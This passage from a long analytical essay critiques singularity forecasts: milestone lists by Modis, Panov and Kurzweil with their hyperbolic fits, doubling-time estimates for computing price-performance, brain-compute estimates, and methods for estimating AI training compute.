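Other writers have drawn up lists of many more turning points than Hanson's few jumps, some starting with the birth of the universe, and measured the time between each entry and the next. The intervals get shorter towards the present, and the curves fitted to them reach infinity at dates such as 2004, 2027 and 2029. But people choose the turning points, usually long after they happened. If they remember recent events better than distant ones, the intervals will shrink even if history has not sped up.

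### The "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil's best-known chart of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity", appears early in *The Singularity Is Near* and plots major events from the first life on Earth to the computer. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website, the horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. For example, if agriculture began 11,000 years ago and the wheel followed 4,900 years ago, agriculture is at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,100 on the vertical axis. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

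Kurzweil printed several versions of the chart. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) found the sources for this one too obscure to reconstruct its dates. He could get the dates for another version, "Canonical Milestones", because Kurzweil took it from a published list by Modis, the physicist who argues that exponential trends turn into S-curves.

### How Modis compiled the list

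Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he gathered thirteen lists, with 302 dates in all, for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). They included a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Modis added a list of his own, partly because the others had neglected the twentieth century.

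He then sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider further back, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became the date of a "canonical" milestone. The 28 milestones run from the big bang to the Internet, and on average each is about 2.2 times as old as the next. The method contributes to this regular spacing, because buckets that widen with age tend to produce milestones that spread out with age.

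Modis wanted to measure the growth of complexity, which has no accepted unit. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all his milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the interval that follows it, so halving the interval doubles the added complexity. He did not measure complexity in any other way, so his figures for it depend only on the intervals between milestones.

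In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis acknowledges that he supplied the dates for Boyer's list, which had none. His own list consisted of guesses, and both lists relied heavily on the other twelve in his collection. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list has dates for the whole period, and one second of Sagan's calendar represents about 475 years, so it can hardly separate modern events. Modis also complains that Kurzweil claimed fifteen independent sources when one was the average of thirteen others.

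Averaging also distorts individual dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late, because its date was merged with those of other events. Modis's 2012 version of the list also appears to contain a misprint. It puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago, while the 2002 article has them the other way round.

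### A curve that ends in 2029

Korotayev, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, divided one by each interval on Modis's list to get a rate, in milestones per year. He then looked for the hyperbola that came closest to these rates and found

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year and y is the rate. In 1829, for example, 200 years before the end date, the formula gives about one milestone per century, and in the year 29 it gives about one per thousand years. It becomes infinite in 2029. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is 0.999. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic and that Kurzweil seems not to have noticed the date it implied.

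The intervals on the list vary a good deal, even though R² is 0.999. The interval after the first mammals is 34% of the time that then remained until 2029, and the interval after the first stone tools is 75%. R² is high because the ages on the list span a factor of more than a hundred million, so an error of a factor of two is small by comparison. If each interval were drawn at random, anywhere between 10% and 90% of the time remaining, R² over the same span would still be about 0.99.

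Most of the milestones are too old to help fix the date either. Moving the end of the curve from 2029 to 2000 changes the age of agriculture by about a quarter of one per cent, and the age of the dinosaurs by far less. Only the last few ages change noticeably. With an end date of 2000, every interval between milestones but one still takes up between a third and three quarters of the time remaining until the end. The exception is the 45 years from the cluster around DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (1950) to the Internet (1995), which takes up 90% of the 50 years left. With an end date of 2029 it takes up 57%, which fits the pattern. The forecast of 2029 therefore depends largely on a single interval, in the century for which Modis relied on his own list.

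Modis read the same interval as a sign of slowdown. It was longer than it would have been if his complexity figures had followed an exponential trend, and an S-curve fitted the figures slightly better. He put the curve's midpoint at around 1990 and concluded from this that change was about to slow down and that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. One interval between two loosely dated clusters is very little evidence for either claim.

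Korotayev also expects a slowdown. He thinks the infinity in the fitted curve marks an inflection point, after which evolution on Earth slows for a long time, and that this slowing began some decades before 2029. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of hyperbola, with nearly the same end date, until its growth began to slow in the early 1970s. He also cites studies that found economic and technical progress slowing. None of this evidence comes from the list, and the fitted curve contains no slowdown.

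### Lists that thin out with age

Suppose that each event on a list is half as old as the one before. After an event of age x, the next event has the age x/2, so the interval between them is also x/2. The rate is one divided by the interval:

rate = 2/x

This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, in which x is the time left until 2029. If each event is r times as old as the one before, the rate is 1/((1 − r)·x), which becomes infinite when x reaches zero for any r below 1. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of 0.51, so the formula restates that each milestone on Modis's list is about half as old as the previous one. Compilers count ages back from their own time, so any list with this spacing gives a singularity date near the year it was compiled.

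The table shows two lists of made-up events, one compiled in 1700 and one in 2000. Each compiler picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years earlier.

| Age of event | List from 1700 | List from 2000 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 years | 100: a kingdom falls | 400: a religion spreads | 800 |
| 800 years | 900: a better plough | 1200: a great port opens | 400 |
| 400 years | 1300: a plague | 1600: a new lens | 200 |
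| 200 years | 1500: a sea route | 1800: a spinning machine | 100 |
| 100 years | 1600: a peace treaty | 1900: a vaccine | 50 |
| 50 years | 1650: an accurate clock | 1950: a computer | none yet |

The first list fits the formula 2/(1700 − t) and the second fits 2/(2000 − t), both perfectly, so the first compiler would expect infinitely fast change in 1700 and the second in 2000. Their dates differ because they chose different events from the same past. The first list has four events between 1300 and 1700, while the second has one, because by 2000 hardly anyone cares about the sea route, the treaty or the clock.

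Soon after Kurzweil's book came out, the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005) that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. On such a chart, the interval between events is always about half their age, so a line that stops a month ago implies an interval of a week or two, and one that stops yesterday implies about twelve hours.

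The technology writer Kevin Kelly built a more general argument on this in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his blog, The Technium. He argued that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back on accelerating growth.

Kelly is right only if people in 1800 would have chosen different events from those on Modis's list, with more from the eighteenth century and fewer from the distant past. Cutting the list off at 1800 would not move the predicted date to 1800, because the remaining events would keep their dates, and if they fitted a hyperbola ending in 2029 perfectly, they would still fit it.

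In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that a historian in 1525 might have listed Western printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and if the gaps keep halving, to 12 years, then 6, then 3, the series ends in 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much room as the period from four to eight, and important events would always seem to be speeding up.

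Schmidhuber had made his own list of milestones, which runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the World Wide Web. Each entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before, and he allowed an error of about 10% in each date. The entry for 1400 covers nearly three centuries, from the Mongol Empire to the Reformation, so it would have been hard not to find events that fit. Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list because he was born in 1963 and hoped to live to see 2040.

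Modis also raises the objection against his own data. At the end of his 2012 chapter, he asks whether milestones only seem to crowd together toward the present because events lose importance as they recede into the past. He concedes that this effect alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (May 2006) that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis can't validly be extended. He wrote that the charts were meant only to show that biological and technological evolution had accelerated. He thus addresses Drum's extension of the line and concedes that the "Countdown" provides no date. But he doesn't answer Schmidhuber, whose explanation would account for the appearance of acceleration even if there had been none.

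Some of the acceleration is probably real. Stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years, and gaps in human memory do not explain that. But the lists do not show how much of the pattern comes from history and how much from the people who compiled them.

### The defence from independent lists

Korotayev objected to many of the milestones' descriptions and dates and to the choice of events, and he began to take the lists seriously only when a second one gave the same result. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had drawn up the second list in Moscow at about the same time as Modis was compiling his in Geneva, and neither knew of the other. They had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while most of Panov's sources were Russian.

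Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Korotayev fitted it in the same way and found that the number of revolutions per year was 1.886 divided by the years left until 2027, also with an R² of 0.999. The end dates of the two fits are two years apart, and both constants are close to 2.

This rules out one compiler copying the other and makes a mistake peculiar to Modis an unlikely explanation. But the two men could still have shared a bias. Both looked back from around 2000 and wanted a manageable number of turning points to cover billions of years. If people generally list fewer events from the distant past, two people making lists independently in the same decade will get similar curves.

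The differences between the lists make the agreement harder to interpret. Korotayev found that the origin of life was the only event with more or less the same name and date in both Modis's and Panov's lists. From 400 million to 150,000 years ago, the two lists hardly correspond. This may mean that history has no fixed set of major turning points, since two careful compilers should have found many of the same ones. But Modis and Panov could also have taken different samples from a long series of events that really was speeding up, which would produce similar curves too. Both explanations fit the two lists equally well.

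Comparing lists from different periods would be a better test. They should all give the same date if the singularity is real, but later lists should give later dates if it is a product of hindsight. There are very few such lists to compare. Korotayev mentions that the American historian Henry Adams made two calculations in 1909. One gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, which fits the sceptics' view, and the other gave 2025, which fits the defenders' view.

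The date also depends on the method. Panov used a different calculation on his own list and got 2004, 23 years before the date Korotayev got from it. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, got 1981 from a series he published in 2001. Given these differences, the closeness of 2027 and 2029 looks partly like luck.

As further support, Korotayev cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that world population grew by a similar factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, between each of Panov's revolutions in human history, and that the intervals shrank by about the same factor. This pattern follows from the two curves. Population on von Foerster's curve doubles whenever the time left halves, so any list whose events halve that time at each step will show population doubling at each step, even if the events are trivial.

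A physical mechanism might make the pattern more credible. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose that new milestones come from combinations of earlier ones. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of milestones, which produces the same hyperbola. Growth reaches infinity only when their equations treat time as continuous. If the model moves in separate steps, growth is explosive but finite at every date, so Bellina and colleagues advise against using their fitted values for long-term prediction. They also fault earlier work for treating the milestone and population curves as products of one process, because the hyperbola describes the number of people but only the rate at which new milestones arrive. The mechanism is plausible, but the pattern it explains may come from the way people make lists.

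### Counting the milestones of 2025

Modis wrote in 2012 that if the exponential pattern continued, the single year 2025 would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. His list has three for that century, at about 1900, 1950 and 1995, so 2025 would have needed at least four to fit the pattern.

The figure does not match his table. There, the exponential trend brings milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. By 2025 the formula no longer has a value. Korotayev's curve, which ends later, gives only about half a milestone for 2025, and no calendar year on it has more milestones than the whole twentieth century until 2028. An uneventful 2025 is therefore consistent with that curve. The broader point behind the check is still sound, since both versions require many major milestones within a few years.

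It is much less clear that anyone could count these milestones. Modis's entry for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Counted separately, these would be six milestones, and the twentieth century would have far more than three. If recent events were combined in the same way, everything that happened in 2025 would probably be part of one entry for the early twenty-first century. The check therefore compares single events in one year with clusters that cover decades.

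People who compile these lists also need time to see what mattered. Someone once told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that people a thousand years from now will remember either. But he argued that major milestones are obvious at once, as the Internet was, and that by 2012 there was still no candidate for the milestone due in 2009.

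About twenty years after the original article, in an update also called *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential trend had failed, because he had seen none of the milestones it predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. His S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone that had already happened, comparable to the Internet, and forecast the next for 2050 to 2052.

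By Modis's own count, a milestone came at least eight years before the S-curve predicted it. A defender of the exponential trend could also date that milestone to the 2010s, when researchers developed the methods behind today's AI systems, which would fill one of the gaps Modis had found. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil set a rule in advance for what counts as a milestone or how to date one that took years to develop, so the same decade can count for or against the forecast.

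## Measurements of the price and performance of computers

Computers are better documented than ancient populations or turning points in history, because manufacturers publish the speed and price of their machines and anyone can test them. Yet published doubling times for computing range from less than one year to about three. Over two decades, the slowest rate gives a hundredfold gain and the fastest gives more than a millionfold. Much of the spread comes from choices researchers make before fitting a trend line.

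### How to calculate a doubling time

Researchers can measure the progress of computers by the number of transistors on a chip, peak speed, speed on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), or price-performance, which is speed per unit of money, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares two Nvidia chips. The GB300 of 2025 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed. Over those nine years, speed doubled every 1.2 years and price-performance doubled every 1.7 years.

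Even peak speed depends on how it is measured, because AI programs can work with short, imprecise numbers, which chips process faster than long ones. A commenter on *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, gave two figures for Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card. The first is about 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second. The second is 1,321 trillion, using 8-bit numbers in circuits built for AI and counting multiplications by zero that the card skips. The second figure is 16 times the first, a difference of four doublings for the same card. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by using a single format that represents numbers to about seven decimal places. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the gain for AI programs that can use shorter numbers.

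Researchers must also choose whether to include every machine on sale, a typical machine or only the record-setters. According to Epoch AI, the best AI chip on the market in the third quarter of 2025 offered 18 times as much performance per dollar as the worst. Comparing an ordinary old machine with a record-setting new one will count part of this gap as progress.

The researcher next corrects the figures for inflation. Without this correction, Epoch AI's latest growth rate for AI chips drops from 49% a year to 45%. The researcher then takes the logarithm of each corrected figure, plots it against time and fits a straight line. If the line rises by 0.122 powers of ten a year, the doubling time is log₁₀ 2 divided by that slope, or 0.301/0.122, about 2.5 years.

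The same percentage growth rate can imply different doubling times, depending on how the rate is defined. Some economists quote logarithmic growth rates, in which 45% a year means a doubling time of 0.693/0.45, or 1.5 years. Epoch AI quotes ordinary annual rates, in which 45% a year means a doubling time of 0.693/ln 1.45, or 1.9 years.

Errors in the oldest measurements matter most because they change the slope of the trend line. If a dollar bought a million operations per second twenty years ago and buys a billion today, performance per dollar has risen 1,000-fold, and the doubling time is 20 × 0.693/6.908, or 2.0 years. The table shows how the doubling time changes if the older figure is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

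| True figure 20 years ago | Rise in 20 years | Doubling time | Wait for a further million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000-fold | 1.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 million | 1,000-fold | 2.0 years | 40 years |
| 10 million | 100-fold | 3.0 years | 60 years |

One bad measurement can therefore move a forecast by decades. The same error matters less in a longer record. With a trillion-fold rise over 60 years, it changes the estimated doubling time from 1.5 years to only 1.4 or 1.6. But a line fitted to a long record also averages over periods when progress ran at very different speeds.

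### Moore's law and the eighteen months

Moore's law began as a count of components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, considered how many components a chip should have for each one to cost the least. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon over more parts, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the chip. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore extended the trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. He later recalled nine doublings instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

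Moore revised the rate in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), after splitting the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but the total increase was about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which Moore thought could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by 1980. Over a decade, this revision reduces the forecast gain from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

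Moore was looking at a new kind of memory chip that left designers little room for improvement. Mollick (2006) recounts in a history of the law that the chip failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and that the slowdown came almost at once. The two-year doubling time still turned out to be right.

The doubling time of 18 months that many people credit to Moore came from Dave House of Intel, according to the Los Angeles Times. Moore told the paper, "I never said 18 months." An archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, says House was estimating the performance of the whole chip, which depends on both the number of transistors and their speed. If the number doubles every two years, speed has to double only every six years for performance to double every 18 months. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* gives the same doubling time for the capacity of computers between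 1975 and 2009, so House's estimate was a good one.

Moore also left chips out of his 1975 graph. It has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, he later explained, no product of those years came close to what was technically possible. That is reasonable for a graph of the technical frontier. But in 1977 his Intel partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without that qualification, and readers took it for a record of steady growth in chips generally. Mollick writes that the missing chips would have fallen below the line. He also describes how companies came to plan production around Moore's law, which made it partly self-fulfilling. A trend that an industry works to maintain can be very regular, but that doesn't guarantee that the industry can keep it up.

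### From clerks to computers

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, is the longest careful record of computing costs. It covers 253 devices and begins with people doing sums on paper. Nordhaus gives hand calculation a computing power of 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. The human speeds come from a 1909 publication of the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec and Nordhaus's own tests. In the Burroughs comparison, a clerk with an adding machine did in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand.

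No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He compared the oldest machines by how fast they added, and if a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its user added repeatedly. For later machines he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and the length of the numbers, and for recent ones he used benchmarks. To calculate cost, he spread the purchase price over the machine's working life, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added the running costs. By this method, a million units of calculation took a clerk 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006 the same work cost about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ on a computer.

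That is a fall by a factor of about seven trillion. The factor is 73 trillion when measured against wages instead of prices, because wages rose about ten times as much as prices.

Chaining different tests together could have let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, these times make the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the 410 billion in the chained index. This agreement supports the chaining more than it supports the unit of measurement. On the times alone, with the formula's own weighting, the Dell was only about 46 billion times as fast as a person. The formula adds the other factor of ten for memory and longer numbers.

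The early data are also weak. Nordhaus considers the figures reasonably reliable for 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. He still finds a clear break in the trend around 1944, before which costs hardly fell. Since 1945, performance per dollar has grown at a logarithmic rate of 45% a year, doubling every 1.5 years. His draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), gave a growth rate of 55% a year from 1940 for computing power. Much of the difference may come from how the rates are expressed, since an ordinary annual rate of 55% equals a logarithmic rate of 44%.

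AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* points out that an axis in the draft seems to be mislabelled by about seven powers of ten. Such an error shifts every point equally, so it doesn't change the doubling time. But with a doubling time of two years, it would shift any forecast of when computers reach a fixed level by about 46 years, because seven powers of ten are about 23 doublings.

### Kurzweil's curve

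Kurzweil based his date of 2045 for the singularity on the trend in his chart of calculations per second per $1,000. The chart's source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes magazine articles, an army report and chronologies of computing from the web. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil says he chose the leading computer of the year for each point. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who updates the chart, notes in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) that it omits thousands of machines that would fall below the line. One of Jurvetson's points is a prediction for 2026, based on moving an existing chip to a newer manufacturing process.

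According to Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He turned this acceleration into a formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

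Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. The table compares the formula's doubling times with those calculated from Nordhaus's rates for each decade.

| Period | Doubling time from Nordhaus's data | Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
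| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

In Nordhaus's data, doubling times lengthen for forty years, drop sharply and then lengthen a little. Kurzweil was right that computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year when he wrote, but on these data he was extrapolating from an unusually fast period rather than from a steady acceleration.

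Kurzweil's theoretical argument for the formula doesn't fit it well either. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources spent on it. If resources grow exponentially, the result is a double exponential. But under these assumptions, the fitted curve implies that resources grew by only 1.2% a year. By Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so their share alone grew by nearly 6% a year. If Kurzweil's mechanism were right, that much investment should have produced far more acceleration than his curve shows.

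The formula reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, and Kurzweil estimated that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He was not consistent about the dates. A timeline in Computerwoche gives his date for 10¹⁶ as 2020, and the main text of the 2005 book puts 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s, although the formula reaches that level in 2026.

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the book, correctly claims that the forecast for 2023 missed by two orders of magnitude on Kurzweil's own data. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil gave his latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. This is 1/74 of the forecast, and the formula predicted that level for 2017. If the formula was right in 2005, price-performance doubled about 11 times in the next 18 years instead of the required 18, so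 the doubling time was about 1.6 years instead of 1.0. That is still extremely fast, but it is close to the average since 1939 and shows no sign of acceleration.

The LessWrong post defends the accelerating curve. Its author added a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's plot and judged the trend intact. The card offers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what the formula predicts, but a gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than a century of progress. Like Kurzweil, the author expects a new technology to take over whenever progress in an old one slows, so a short recent record would show only the slowdown. The post estimates that computing will be about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030 on the accelerating curve and about 10 times cheaper on an ordinary exponential. Commenters objected that transistors cannot be smaller than atoms and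 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop improving.

### The price of AI chips

Epoch AI's latest figures allow a partial check. To compare chips designed for different number formats, the group multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For each quarter since 2023, it then divides the total performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. Widely sold chips therefore count for more than record-setting chips that sell in small numbers.

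On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted line gives growth of 49% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The first and last figures alone give a doubling time of 2.1 years, because progress was uneven. Price-performance grew at 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecast based on either period alone would be useless.

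Kurzweil's formula requires a ninefold gain over the same period, while the average AI chip made a 2.5-fold gain. The comparison is loose because Kurzweil tracks record-setting computers and Epoch AI tracks purchases, but purchases should follow the records after a delay. Even the best chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, offers about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, about a twentieth of the forecast for 2023. That figure is generous because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs may not approach.

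### Why the doubling times differ

| Source | Quantity | Machines | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components per chip at lowest cost | Chips up to 1965 | 1 year |
| Moore, 1975 | Components per chip | Most complex chips, forecast for the 1980s | 2 years |
| Mollick | Transistors per square millimetre | Memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 2.2 years |
| Nordhaus | Computing power per dollar | Computers, 1945–2006 | 1.5 years |
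| Kurzweil's data | Calculations per second per dollar | Record-setters, 1939–2023 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI | FLOP per second per dollar | All graphics chips in its dataset | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | FLOP per second per dollar | Graphics chips for machine learning | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | Bit-operations per second per dollar | AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

These figures can all be right. Transistor counts leave out the increasing speed of each transistor, so they should grow more slowly than performance. Long records of computing power include the jumps from relays to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors, while a record of graphics chips covers a single technology. Counting FLOPs (arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers) in a fixed number format leaves out the gains from using shorter formats.

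Some of the difference is probably a real slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record of computing costs to new types of chip and to cloud computing. They found that costs have kept falling quickly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Memory has improved more slowly than processors. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by Epoch AI, estimates that chip speed doubles every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and the rate at which data moves in and out of memory double about every four years. A faster processor helps little if it has to wait for data, so a forecast based on peak speed alone will tend to be too optimistic.

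Official statistics show a slower trend still. US government price indexes for computers fell by roughly a fifth a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by about half each year on his logarithmic scale. Part of the difference arises because the indexes cover whole computers, not just their computing power. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a $218 processor, and the prices of the drives, case and software were not falling nearly as fast as the processor's.

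### Higher prices for the same performance

A price-performance trend can reverse even when no machine gets slower. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce, and the price of phones and computers rose. If a phone's price rises by 25% and its speed stays the same, it delivers 20% less performance per dollar. At a doubling time of two years, that cancels nearly eight months of progress.

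The LessWrong author had expected demand for AI to make chips cheaper, but in 2026 it made memory more expensive. Epoch AI's series could not have shown such a change, because it ends in 2025 and assigns most chips one price for their whole time on the market. The shortage may pass once manufacturers build more factories, in which case it will be a small deviation from a long trend. But a forecast that depends on what $1,000 buys in a given year has to account for shortages as well as engineering, because buyers pay the actual price.

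### From operations to a human brain

Many forecasters assume that machines would match people once they had the computing power of the brain. This power is usually estimated by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the signals per second. The LessWrong post uses 86 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 signals per second, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A commenter replied that connections carry fewer than 10 signals per second, which would lower the result by at least a factor of ten.

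Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹, the product of 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal. In his 2024 book he lowered the main estimate to 10¹⁴, and on Science Friday he said "about a trillion", or 10¹². His forecast that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a brain by 2023 came true under the 2024 estimate, but missed by a factor of 74 under the estimate he had used to make it.

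The table starts from Kurzweil's own figure for 2023 and shows when $1,000 would buy each estimate.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling in 1.5 years | Doubling in 2 years | Doubling in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | before 2023 | before 2023 | before 2023 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2032 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2037 | 2042 | 2052 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2047 | 2055 | 2072 |

The predicted date depends more on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on the doubling time. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10¹⁹, a factor of ten million, which equals 46 years of progress at a doubling time of two years. More data on chips can narrow only the range of doubling times.

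Counting operations may also be the wrong way to compare brains with computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead compares how fast they move information internally, using a benchmark that counts the links a machine follows per second. It estimates that the brain follows between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second, within a factor of ten above the supercomputers of the time. Computing at that rate cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour at the prices of the day. The range is narrower than the one for operations, but it depends on assumptions about which signals in the brain correspond to links in a computer.

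Nordhaus's index assigns a computing power of 1 to a person doing arithmetic and 400 billion to an office computer of the early 2000s. By this measure, machines overtook people more than a century ago. But the same office computer was far behind the human brain if the comparison is based on what neurons might be computing. Neither comparison indicates when a machine could run a company or do original research.

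The fastest supercomputer of November 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, provides a rough test of the link between hardware and ability. Its peak speed was 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the brain needs only 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the hardware for human-level intelligence existed then, but nobody knew how to program it. One enormous machine may not be enough, and progress may have had to wait until thousands of researchers could afford to experiment. That is a good reason to track prices instead of speed records. But the date then depends on how cheap computing must be before someone finds the right software, and price data don't show that.

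## Estimates of the computing power and efficiency of AI training

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, is a closer proxy for what AI systems can do than computing prices are, because it measures how much computing developers used and not just how much they could buy. The largest developers have mostly stopped publishing it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Published doubling times for the compute used in the largest training runs range from 3.4 to about 7 months. Estimates of how fast developers are learning to get more out of each operation vary much more.

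### Two ways to count the operations

A language model contains a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

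Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, calculates layer by layer that training the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over a third more, because some of the parameters form a lookup table that needs no arithmetic. For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters.

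The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

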